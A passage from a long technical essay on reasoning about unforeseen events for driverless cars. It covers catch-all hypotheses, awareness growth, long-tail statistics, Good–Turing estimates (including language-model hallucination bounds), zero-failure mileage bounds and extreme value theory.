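where the $H_j$ are all the situations missing from the list. Nobody can write down these terms, and the result can depend almost entirely on them. Suppose "something else" has a probability of 0.01, and the camera picks up a pattern that has a probability of only 0.001 if one of the listed outcomes is happening. If the pattern has a probability of 0.5 under "something else", the updated probability of "something else" is about 0.83. If it has a probability of 0.0001, the updated figure is about 0.001. The car should probably stop in one case and carry on in the other.

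Chloé de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* traces this complaint to the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who wrote of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all. Shimony avoided the problem by calculating only within the list. Each investigation has its own local set of possibilities, and every probability is conditional on one of them being true. But the listed probabilities then add up to 1 whatever the camera records, so the car can't use them to judge whether its list is incomplete.

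A local list may also need frequent revision. The philosopher John Earman, in a passage de Canson quotes, wrote that conversations, idle speculation and even dreams constantly introduce new possibilities. He also considered using a single catch-all for everything outside the theories already stated.

De Canson defends the catch-all. In her main example, someone receives a wrapped book and has considered only that it might be a novel or poetry. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to expect something else, without being able to say what. Listed hypotheses can also be as obscure as the catch-all. Someone with no training in physics may hear that supersymmetry and quantum gravity are the two leading theories, but they understand neither any better than "some other theory".

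She is right that people can have evidence about a possibility they can't describe, and this can also happen on the road. A vehicle is more likely to encounter workers in high-visibility jackets standing in the middle of a live junction if something unusual is happening, whatever it is. But this inference relies on knowing how people behave when something has gone wrong, just as the recipient relied on knowing the giver's tastes. The designers have to provide that knowledge, or the system has to learn it. Where no such knowledge connects the evidence to the possibility, the likelihood remains a guess.

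De Canson's defence concerns belief, so it leaves the utility of the catch-all open. Suppose the other driver goes through the red light with probability 0.001, which makes the expected loss of going 2 and of waiting 5. Now give "something else" a probability of 0.01 and scale the other outcomes down to share 0.99. If "something else" brings a loss of *x* for going and *y* for waiting, the expected losses are

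$$\text{going: } 1.98 + 0.01x \qquad \text{waiting: } 4.95 + 0.01y.$$

Waiting is better only if *x* exceeds *y* by more than 297. If the unlisted event is a house blocking the lane, going could easily be that much worse. If it is a runaway trailer rolling towards the car from behind, waiting is worse. The designers have to choose one pair of losses to cover both events, along with everything else they haven't thought of.

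Economists have worked out how a person's choices could reveal a utility for consequences nobody can yet describe. That utility would measure the person's attitude to the unknown rather than estimate what the unlisted event would do to the car.

### Revising beliefs when the list grows

Designers sometimes discover a missing outcome and add it to the list. Philosophers and economists use "unawareness" for the earlier state, in which a person has not thought of the outcome at all, and "growth in awareness" for the discovery. Ordinary Bayesian learning does not cover such discoveries, because Bayes's rule only moves probability among outcomes already on the list.

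The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for this situation, under which the old outcomes keep the same probabilities relative to one another. If *A* and *B* are old outcomes that can't happen together, *P* is the old distribution and *P*⁺ the new one, then

$$\frac{P^{+}(A)}{P^{+}(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

Suppose a car's model predicts what another driver will do at an intersection, and its designers then realise that the driver might make a U-turn. If they give the U-turn a probability of 0.2, they multiply the probability of each old outcome by 0.8 so that the total is still 1.

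| Other driver's action | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Turns left | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Goes straight on | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Turns right | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Makes a U-turn | Not listed | 0.2 |

Turning left is still twice as probable as going straight on. The calculation reverses ordinary Bayesian learning. If the car later learned that the driver was not making a U-turn, dividing the other three probabilities by 0.8 would restore them to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The rule does not determine the 0.2, so the designers still have to choose it.

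Keeping the ratios makes sense if the discovery is not evidence about the old outcomes. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that sometimes it is. In one of their examples, a man's partner says she is working late, but he sees her entering his best friend's house and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. He now thinks an affair is less likely, relative to the possibility that the two are just warm friends. The ratio between two old possibilities has therefore changed, and he does not seem irrational.

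The same can happen at the intersection. If the designers learned about U-turns because drivers were turning round at a closed road ahead, "goes straight on" should become much less probable relative to "turns left". Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later generalised the theory so that a discovery can rule out possibilities that people had accepted, as a complete closure would rule out going straight on.

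Defenders of the rule could reply that the old and new beliefs are about different things, because "they are having an affair" means something else once a party is possible. Steele and Stefánsson find this reply artificial. It would also make the rule much less useful, because the rule would no longer apply to the beliefs people want to revise.

A more promising reply is that the man first adds the party to his list with the old ratios intact, and then revises the ratios through ordinary learning. Steele and Stefánsson object that the second step would be spontaneous and hard to justify, because he has observed nothing new since his friend spoke. In an engineered system, though, new data can justify the second step. Engineers can add "makes a U-turn" with the old ratios intact and then retrain the model on recordings that include the new label, which will change the ratios because the counts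 have changed. Reverse Bayesianism then provides a starting point until the recordings are available. The objection still applies if there are no recordings and the discovery itself is relevant, as with the road closure.

De Canson would start from a list that already included "something else". Suppose the three original outcomes had probabilities of 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09, and "something else" had 0.1. On discovering U-turns, the designers might move 0.06 from "something else" to the new entry and leave the other three unchanged. But "something else" shrinks with every discovery. If each discovery takes half of what is left, its probability falls from 0.1 to 0.0125 after three. A run of surprises is usually a reason to expect more of them, so the designers would have to raise the probability of "something else" by lowering those of the listed outcomes, including the original three.

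### New outcomes and finer distinctions

Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two kinds of growth in awareness. Expansion adds a possibility that was not covered before, while refinement splits an existing one. In their example, somebody choosing a film has considered thrillers and comedies in French and German. Realising that the film might be a drama is an expansion. Realising that the language might be easy or difficult is a refinement, because the language of every film already considered was one or the other.

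The U-turn at the intersection is an expansion. In the original go-or-wait example, the other car drives through with probability 0.02 and a loss of 1,000. The designers might refine this outcome by splitting it into driving through fast, with probability 0.005 and a loss of 2,500, and driving through slowly, with probability 0.015 and a loss of 500. Together, these contribute 12.5 + 7.5 = 20 to the expected loss of going, the same as before. The split becomes useful if the car can measure the other car's speed and respond differently to each case.

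Refinement can change the old probabilities too. In another version of the film example, the person thinks that the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose easy language, and associates easy language with thrillers. Once the person considers the difficulty of the language, a thriller seems more likely. Similarly, a designer who splits "drives through" according to whether the driver is looking at a phone may realise how common phones are on that street, and raise the total probability of "drives through" above 0.02.

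Some discoveries don't fit neatly into either category. An earlier version of Karni and Vierø's paper treats new links between known acts and known consequences separately, because they make possible events that the chooser had considered impossible. The blank cell between "building" and "travels along roads" is a gap of this kind if the designers had thought about the combination and dismissed it.

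*The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (Devereaux and Koppl, 2024) instead classifies novelty by how much of a model it changes. A car approaching faster than any on record only gives an existing variable a new value. A U-turn adds a new type of outcome. If a town removed its traffic lights and let vehicles agree by radio who goes first, the designers would need a new theory of the junction, because the colour of a light would no longer explain anyone's behaviour.

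De Canson thinks that the distinction between expansion and refinement disappears once the catch-all is on the list, because every new outcome then comes from splitting "something else". This is a simpler account of belief, and Steele and Stefánsson concede that it is more elegant than their own. In a driverless car, however, it matters which entry the designers split. If they divide "drives through" into fast and slow, both parts can keep the loss of 1,000 until somebody measures them properly, and braking is a sensible response to either. If they separate the house from "something else", the only loss they have for it is the placeholder they chose before they knew what the outcome was.

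## What the tail of a training distribution is

Engineers might say that a house on a lorry belongs to the "long tail" of driving. The phrase suggests a graph of how often situations occur, which drops steeply after the common ones and stays low through the increasingly rare ones. But writers on autonomous systems use "tail" for at least four different things, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

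### Four meanings of "tail"

| Meaning | What puts a case there | At the intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Low density | Few recordings have similar measurements | A car approaches the red light at 140 km/h |
| Rare category | Its category seldom occurs | An ambulance crosses against the red light |
| Extreme loss | The result is far worse than usual | The driverless car goes, and another car hits it at full speed |
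| Outside the support | The training distribution gives it no probability | It is raining, and engineers recorded only on dry days |

Density is probability per unit of whatever the car measures, such as probability per km/h of speed. Density can be low in the middle of a scale as well as at the ends. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes training data with one cluster of recordings from dry roads and another from wet roads. A damp road falls between the clusters, and the car may treat it as entirely dry or entirely wet.

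The ambulance belongs to a rare category, and if it hits the driverless car, the case also belongs to the tail of extreme losses. A rare case can be harmless, such as a horse and cart waiting at the light, and something as common as drivers looking at their phones can cause terrible crashes. The loss also depends on what the driverless car does, since if the car waits, the ambulance won't harm it. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, deals with how large the worst losses may be.

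The tail of a distribution has some probability, so anyone who keeps drawing from the distribution will eventually get a case from the tail. Rain isn't rare in most cities, but if the training recordings come only from dry days, rain is strictly outside the training distribution, not in its tail. Ten million more recordings from dry days would still contain no rain. To record rain, engineers have to go out on different days, which changes the training distribution.

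A data set alone may not show whether something missing from it was very rare or impossible under the training distribution. Koopman gives the example of learning the payouts of the American Powerball lottery from a million tickets. The grand prize has odds of about 1 in 292 million, so the sample has only about a 0.3% chance of including one, although the prize is part of the distribution. Koopman calls anything under-represented in or missing from the training data an "edge case", however common it is in the world. His definition covers the cases a car may handle badly, but it doesn't distinguish those that more of the same recording would capture from those that it never would.

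### Why low density is a poor test of strangeness

A value's density under the training distribution can show how strange it is when the value is a single measurement, such as speed, but density can be badly misleading for a camera image, which consists of thousands of measurements.

Consider a standard Gaussian distribution in 10,000 dimensions. Each point has 10,000 coordinates, and each coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared distance of a point *x* from the centre is

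$$\|x\|^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_{10{,}000}^2.$$

Each squared coordinate averages 1, so their sum is about 10,000 and the distance is about √10,000 = 100. The standard deviation of the distance is only about 0.7, so nearly every draw lies between 98 and 102 units from the centre.

The density is proportional to $e^{-\|x\|^2/2}$, so it is highest at the centre, where it is about 10<sup>2171</sup> times as high as at a distance of 100. Draws still almost never land near the centre, because the probability of a region depends on its volume as well as its density, and there is very little volume there. A ball with half the radius of another has only 1/2<sup>10,000</sup> of its volume. Statisticians call the region that holds nearly all the draws the typical set, which here is a thin shell.

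Suppose engineers fit a Gaussian model to camera images. Its centre is the average of all the training images, which is a blur. If a fault made the camera produce that blur, the image would have the highest possible density under the model, even though nothing like it appeared in training. A low-density alarm would miss the blur unless it also went off for all ordinary traffic. Real pixels are neither independent nor Gaussian, so the example doesn't describe them exactly, but the same problem affects density-based detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

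### Inside and outside the training data

Another common test is whether a model is interpolating between its training examples or extrapolating beyond them. The convex hull gives one exact version of this test. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define interpolation as a new point falling inside or on the edge of the training data's hull. They argue that interpolation almost never happens when the data has more than about 100 dimensions.

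They start from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of *N* earlier points approaches 1 if *N* is above a threshold, and 0 if it is below. The threshold is

$$N = \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}.$$

For 100 dimensions, this formula gives about 11 trillion points. A new point lies outside the hull if some weighted sum of its coordinates is higher than the same sum for every training point, and extra dimensions allow many more such sums. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) adds that a new point almost never falls inside the hull when there are more dimensions than data points. A one-megapixel colour image has 3,000,000 dimensions, so this applies to a car trained on a million such images.

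Balestriero and colleagues also tested real photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. A trained neural network turned each photograph into 512 numbers, and the researchers kept 10, 20 or 30 of these at random. The share of test photographs inside the hull of the training photographs was 90% with 10 numbers, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs and were not chosen to be unusual.

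Balestriero and colleagues argue that the difficulty of landing inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. A one-dimensional curve can wind through many dimensions, so new images can still fall outside the hull even if real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that the choice of space matters. When he used a second network to compress the activity in a classifier's last hidden layer into a few dimensions, most test samples fell inside the hull. He too concludes that being inside the hull does not seem to be the relevant criterion.

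Under the convex-hull definition, then, knowing whether an image counts as interpolation does very little to help an engineer predict whether a car will cope. Nearly every new image of the intersection lies outside the hull in pixel space, whether it shows ordinary traffic or a house on a lorry. The hull also differs from the support, since new images of ordinary traffic are inside the support but usually outside the hull. Averaging two training images pixel by pixel, one with a car on the left and one with a car on the right, gives a picture of two half-transparent cars. That picture is inside the hull, though a working camera would hardly ever take it.

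### How rare events add up

Rare categories matter partly because there can be so many of them. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of event that a driverless car can't handle, and each occurs once per million miles on average. Together they occur

$$10{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{100}$$

times per mile, so the car meets one every 100 miles. If engineers fix 100 kinds, 9,900 remain, and the car meets one about every 101 miles. They have removed 1% of the problem.

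In the NASA workshop talk *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) uses similar arithmetic to compare two cars. Each meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and each then drives a billion test miles.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds met during testing | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
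| Result of fixing the kinds met | With luck, no surprises left | One surprise every 1.01 million miles |

A billion miles of testing could make the first car safe but would barely change the second. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concludes that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by test-driving and fixing failures as they occur. In statistics, a distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than an exponential curve. Koopman's argument requires only that rare kinds of event together make up a large share of the probability.

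One reason to expect many kinds of rare situations is that ordinary things can combine in many ways. In one of Koopman's examples, a person rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, so the car should stop and then go once the person has crossed. In another, a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, and the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around. People, poles and stop signs are all common in training data. Fifty common items can form 19,600 groups of three, though most won't need special treatment.

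The argument is weaker when some kinds of edge cases are much more frequent than others. *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), another of Koopman's posts, suggests that, as a rule, the most common 10% of edge cases cause 90% of the encounters with them. If a car encounters an edge case every 100 miles, fixing that 10% leaves one encounter every 1,000 miles. Fixing failures one by one therefore works well at first and reaches its limit later, when the remaining kinds are all rare.

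It also fails if one repair deals with many kinds. A person may count a house, a fallen tree and a sofa as three kinds, but a car that stops for any large object in its lane can use the same response for all three. If such a rule dealt with 9,000 of the 10,000 kinds, the gap between events would grow from 100 miles to 1,000. Koopman accepts that engineers can generalise from what they have seen to whole classes of unusual situations, and that this will help. The strength of his argument therefore depends on how many separate repairs the car needs, which is harder to count than objects.

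Enough driving would also overcome the ceiling in principle. If events arrived independently at a steady rate, the second car in Koopman's comparison would have met about 63% of its 100,000 kinds of event at least once after 100 billion miles. But real events can arrive together. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives the example of unusual-looking pedestrians at Halloween, who could confuse many cars in a fleet on the same night. Engineers would then have no time to fix the problem between the first failure and the next.

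This arithmetic doesn't show whether real roads resemble the first column of the table or the second, and Koopman's 2018 slide on the real world puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that a simple power-law curve fits the tail of risky driving in data from several continents. That is evidence about how often risky behaviour occurs, not how many kinds of surprise there are. Similarly, a limit on the size of losses does not limit the number of different ways to suffer one. This is a problem for an objection to the forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, namely that a long tail must end somewhere because an insurer's payout has a maximum.

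### Why training gives rare cases little weight

Even after a fleet has recorded a rare event, the car may learn little from it. Because training minimises an average, a single recording among a million has a weight of one millionth. Suppose the car's rule has a loss of 1,000 on that recording. Removing that loss lowers the average by 0.001. Reducing the loss by 0.002 on half of the recordings lowers the average by the same amount, even if it makes no difference in practice to how the car drives.

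Training neural networks in small batches makes this worse. At each step, the algorithm takes a batch of recordings and calculates a gradient, which shows how to adjust the network's parameters. With batches of 1,000, about 99.9% of batches contain no example of an event that occurs in one recording per million. When a batch does contain one, the algorithm averages that recording's gradient with 999 others.

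Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, prove a result about how noisy this makes the gradient. They divide the data into ordinary events and safety-critical events, which make up a fraction ρ of the total. They then assume that the gradients from ordinary events average out to zero, and that the typical size of a gradient doesn't depend on which group the event belongs to. Under these assumptions,

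$$\text{variance using all events} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\rho} \times \text{variance using critical events only}.$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that one recording in a million is critical and always gives a gradient of +1, while every other recording gives +1 or −1 with equal chance. The true average gradient is one millionth, but the ordinary recordings add noise of size 1. The algorithm must average about a trillion recordings to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. If it counts the ordinary gradients as zero, about a million recordings are enough.

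Liu and Feng say that the variance grows "exponentially" with rarity, but they define rarity as the number of powers of ten in 1/ρ, so the variance bound is ten times as large for an event one-tenth as likely. They expect their assumption about the size of gradients to hold best at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random. Later, a network that handles ordinary driving well should get small gradients from it, so the noise may be less severe than the bound suggests.

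One remedy is to train only on critical events, which someone must first identify. Liu and Feng's preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), argues that the network needs near misses as well as crashes, because it has to learn what worked as well as what failed. A recording that ends in a crash may also include ordinary driving before another driver does something dangerous.

Liu and Feng argue that the shape of the distribution is not essential to their problem, so the problem can arise without a long tail. Koopman's example of two cars shows how rarity differs from a long tail. Both cars meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles, so critical events are equally rare in their recordings and the gradients could be equally noisy. But the first car has only 100 kinds of surprise to learn, and its engineers can collect examples of every one.

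### How driving datasets choose long-tail scenes

Researchers have published datasets made up mostly of unusual scenes. They disagree about what puts a scene in the long tail, and each selection method misses different cases.

One way to find rare scenes is to count how often their elements appear. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) uses a language model to extract the elements of each scene from written descriptions, then gives rarer elements higher scores. The usual formula for this score is the natural logarithm of the total number of scenes divided by the number containing the element. An element found in one scene in 10,000 would score 9.2, and one found in half the scenes would score 0.7. After ranking the scenes and checking them by hand, the researchers kept 1,000 for their test. Counting works well for finding rare objects, but scoring elements individually can miss the worker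 with the stop sign, because every element of that scene is common.

Another approach judges scenes by what the recording car did. For *nuReasoning* (2026), a vision-language model scores the value of 30-second clips from 1 to 10. A clip has high value only if something unusual clearly changes the car's behaviour, for example by making it brake, wait or take another route. This leaves out oddities that are irrelevant to driving, such as a strange statue beside the road. But it could also leave out a fire hose that the car drove over without slowing down or swerving. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) notes that some other work selects scenes by variations in the car's path instead of by scene type, which could also miss the hose.

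Selecting by category avoids this difficulty, but the categories can include ordinary driving. *OpenLongTail* (2026) reports results for complex intersections, cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones, though most city drivers meet cyclists every day.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,021 clips from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. The clips are for testing and training "end-to-end" systems, which go directly from camera images to a planned path. Waymo sorts driving logs into 11 categories and filters them in several rounds, partly by applying rules to labels that software has already attached to roads and road users. The intersection rules pick out drivers who break the law at traffic lights, turns with poor visibility and no protected signal, and meetings with cable cars. Other categories include debris and special vehicles, and a language model searches the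 logs for particular unusual objects.

In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of logs, the automated search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then accepted about 30% of what it found, which left 0.03% of the total. The rules can miss a scene if the labels are wrong, for example if the software labels a house on a lorry as a building.

Xu and colleagues also had a language model rate the rarity of scenes in several datasets on a scale of 0 to 100, and their own dataset scored highest. But they told the model to consider complexity and risk as well as long-tail factors, so the score mixes rare categories with extreme losses and doesn't measure how often a scene occurs. The 0.03% figure, about one mile in 3,000, is closer to a frequency, but it covers all the categories together. In Koopman's second example, each kind of surprise occurs once in 100 billion miles, so the chance of finding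 a particular kind in the trial logs would have been less than one in 10,000.

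## What statistics can estimate about events never observed

A surprise that occurs once in 100 billion miles will almost certainly be missing from any log that engineers can collect. Statisticians can still use the log to estimate a few things about such missing events, including their total probability and, for some hazards, how severe they could be.

### Counting the kinds that appear once

Suppose a fleet operator has logged 10,000 unusual events and sorted them into kinds, such as "horse on the road" and "traffic light out of order". Of these events, 120 are the only one of their kind in the log. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next unusual event will be of a kind not in the log is therefore 120/10,000, or 1.2%. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. Alan Turing devised the method, and his wartime colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

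If we delete one event from the log at random, there is a 1.2% chance that its kind doesn't appear among the other 9,999, because 120 of the 10,000 events are the only ones of their kind. If all the events are independent draws from one distribution, their order doesn't matter, so the next event has the same chance of being a new kind.

The algebra leads to the same place. Let $p_i$ be the probability of kind *i*. The chance that *n* events don't include kind *i* is $(1-p_i)^n$, so the expected missing mass is

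$$\sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^n.$$

The chance that kind *i* appears exactly once is $n p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds that appear once, $N_1$, and dividing by *n* gives

$$\frac{E[N_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}.$$

This is the expected missing mass after *n* − 1 events instead of *n*, but the difference is tiny in a log of 10,000 events. The operator doesn't need to know any of the $p_i$, or even how many kinds exist.

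*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses a general guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate's error is at most $3\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)/n}$. For 10,000 events and 95% confidence, this limit is about 6 percentage points, much larger than the estimate. But the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution. A count of about 120 independent rare events typically varies by about 11, so an error of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points is more realistic.

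The estimate does not identify the missing events or measure how harmful they are. The 1.2% could consist entirely of strange statues beside the road, or it could include a house on a lorry. An operator could use 1.2% as the probability of a catch-all outcome, "something else", but would still have to choose the losses for that outcome.

The estimate also depends on how the operator defines a kind. If the operator logs brown and grey horses separately, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. If the operator defines kinds by exact time and place, every event is unique and the estimate is 100%. The operator therefore has to choose categories that matter for driving before starting to count.

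### Facts that a language model has seen once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the same count to estimate how often language models make things up. The argument is about base models and facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A base model is a language model that has been trained to match the distribution of a huge body of text, before developers train it further to behave as they want. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

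The Good–Turing estimate assigns about 20% of the probability to birthdays that are missing from the text. A base model is usually well calibrated, which means roughly that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur. It therefore gives about the right total probability to birthdays it has never seen. But it can't distinguish the correct date from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. The estimate uses the birthdays that appeared once only to measure how much probability is missing, and the model may have memorised every one of them.

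*Innovation* (2026), a follow-up paper, distinguishes the two quantities. The missing mass is the probability that the source of the documents gives to unobserved statements, while the hallucination rate is the probability that the trained model gives to hallucinations.

The exact result includes several corrections. With probability at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; s - \delta - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

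Here *s* is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by the number of training examples *N*. *W* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The corrections can be large. With *s* at 20% and a million examples, the terms containing *W* and *N* are 0.5 and 11.8 percentage points, so the formula's lower bound on the error rate is only about 8%, even for perfect calibration. With 100 million examples, the bound rises to about 18%.

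In general, the lower bound on a calibrated model's error rate cannot be much higher. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* describes an algorithm that memorises the facts in its training data and mixes them with random statements it has not seen. The algorithm is useless as a language model, but it is calibrated and its error rate is close to the Good–Turing estimate.

A developer can avoid the bound by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that never hallucinates because it uses a database and a calculator to answer a fixed set of questions and otherwise outputs "I don't know". The bound also assumes that questions come from the same distribution as the training examples, and Kalai and colleagues list unusual questions as a separate source of error.

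### When new kinds make more new kinds possible

Good–Turing applies to the next event, but an operator planning to log a million events also needs to know how quickly new kinds of event will become rarer. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (Loreto, Servedio and colleagues, 2017) reviews models in which the set of possible outcomes grows over time.

The simplest is Herbert Simon's model from the 1950s, in which each event is new with a constant probability. In 1984 Fred Hoppe proposed an urn containing one black ball with weight θ and coloured balls with weight 1. Drawing a coloured ball means returning it with another of the same colour. Drawing the black ball means returning it with a ball of a colour never used before. After *t* draws, the chance that the next draw introduces a new colour is

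$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + t},$$

so new colours become rare quickly.

Neither model allows one discovery to lead to others. Loreto and colleagues add this in an "urn with triggering". After each draw, the ball goes back into the urn with ρ copies of itself, and the first time a colour appears, the urn also gains ν + 1 balls of new colours. If ρ is greater than ν, the number of different colours seen after $t$ draws grows in proportion to $t^{\nu/\rho}$. They show similar growth in real data, with an exponent of about 0.45 for words in a collection of books and 0.78 for the labels that users invented on a bookmarking website.

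The forecast depends heavily on the choice of model. Each model in the table is set to match the fleet's log, with a 1.2% chance of a new kind after 10,000 events, and is then extended to a million events.

| Model | Chance that the next event is new, after 1,000,000 events | New kinds met between event 10,000 and event 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon's constant rate | 1.2% | About 11,900 |
| Power law, exponent 0.78 | 0.44% | About 5,400 |
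| Power law, exponent 0.45 | 0.10% | About 1,900 |
| Hoppe's urn | 0.012% | About 560 |

The operator could narrow the choice of curve by checking how the number of kinds of event grew during the first 10,000 events. Loreto and colleagues tested their model on texts, songs, website labels and edits to Wikipedia, so their results don't show which curve fits driving.

These models partly answer Kauffman's objection that nobody can assign probabilities without a list of outcomes, because they reserve probability for colours that don't exist yet. But a new colour has no properties apart from being new, so someone can use such a model to predict that about 560 new kinds will appear without learning whether a car should brake for any of them.

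### The bound from zero failures

An operator often cares about one particular result, such as a death, and has never recorded one. Suppose that every mile has the same independent probability *F* of a fatal crash. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is $(1-F)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-F)^n = 0.05.$$

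Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-F) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small *F*, $\ln(1-F)$ is very close to −*F*, so

$$F \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a fleet drives a million miles without an event, its operator can claim with 95% confidence that the event's rate is below about 3 per million miles. This means that if the true rate were that high or higher, a fleet would drive a million miles without an event at most 5% of the time. The probability that the true rate is lower also depends on how likely the various rates were before the test, so it need not be 95%.

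This bound doesn't require a list of causes. The operator only has to define the result that matters, such as a death, and a death under a falling house counts the same as a death at a red light. The bound therefore covers unforeseen causes as well as known ones, provided they were already possible during the test miles.

Driving enough miles is difficult. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers in the United States. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by this rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to do this.

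Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015 without a death. On that evidence alone, the 95% upper bound on their death rate was about 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. The bound was this high because the cars had driven far too few miles to show whether they were more or less dangerous than human drivers.

The 275 million miles is also a minimum, because a single death during the test would raise it to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate similar to the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. They also calculate that if the cars were 20% safer than people, a test would need about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years of driving by the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of showing at 95% confidence that the cars were safer. Less severe outcomes are much easier to test because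 they are more common. For reported crashes, the equivalent of the 275 million miles is only 1.6 million miles without a reported crash.

A software update makes this evidence harder to use. Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, that the calculation assumes no change in the system or in how people use it. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, receives an update, and then drives another 75 million miles without a death. The bound is about 0.9 deaths per 100 million miles if all 350 million miles are counted, but 4 if only the miles with the current software are counted.

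Restarting the mileage count at zero after every update is too strict if the update only changes the colour of a button. But an operator who keeps the old miles has to show by other means that the update could not have made the car worse. Kalra and Paddock note that as the cars improve, verifying changes in their performance statistically will take many millions of miles. A developer that updates its software every month would never finish a test before the next update.

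Other evidence can reduce the test mileage needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) combines test miles with evidence from design and verification, using a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only the prior beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that a car meets its target, and the calculation uses the least favourable beliefs consistent with them. An operator could include the old software's record in the prior evidence, but someone would still have to judge how much of it applies to the new software.

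### Estimating larger values than any on record

A death either happens or doesn't, but many hazards have a size, such as the speed of a collision. Extreme value theory uses the largest recorded values to estimate the probability of even larger ones. Engineers choose a high threshold *u* and study only the values above it. In the 1970s, Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved that, for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

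$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale σ sets the size of a typical excess, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the probability falls as *y* grows. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. When ξ is negative, the probability is zero beyond some finite value of *y*.

The shape parameter has a surprisingly large effect. The table gives the chance that a value already above the threshold exceeds it by more than 10, with the scale parameter fixed at 1.

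| Shape ξ | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | The tail ends at exactly 10 | 0 |
| 0 | $e^{-10}$ | 0.00005 |
| 0.2 | $3^{-5}$ | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | $6^{-2}$ | 0.028 |

Multiplying by the share of values that exceed *u* gives the overall probability. Raising the shape parameter from 0 to 0.5 makes the extreme value about 600 times as likely.

Engineers have to estimate the shape from the few values above the threshold. With 100 such values, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.1, so a fitted shape of 0.2 is consistent with a true shape between 0 and 0.4. Over that range, the chance of exceeding the threshold by 10 varies from 0.00005 to 0.018, a factor of nearly 400. Lowering the threshold provides more data, but the formula may then fit badly because many of the values are not in the tail.

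The method also needs a scale, such as collision speed, on which the unseen event is a larger version of events that people have seen. It can't be used for an event such as meeting a house on a lorry, because that event is not an extreme value of any quantity in recordings of ordinary traffic.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

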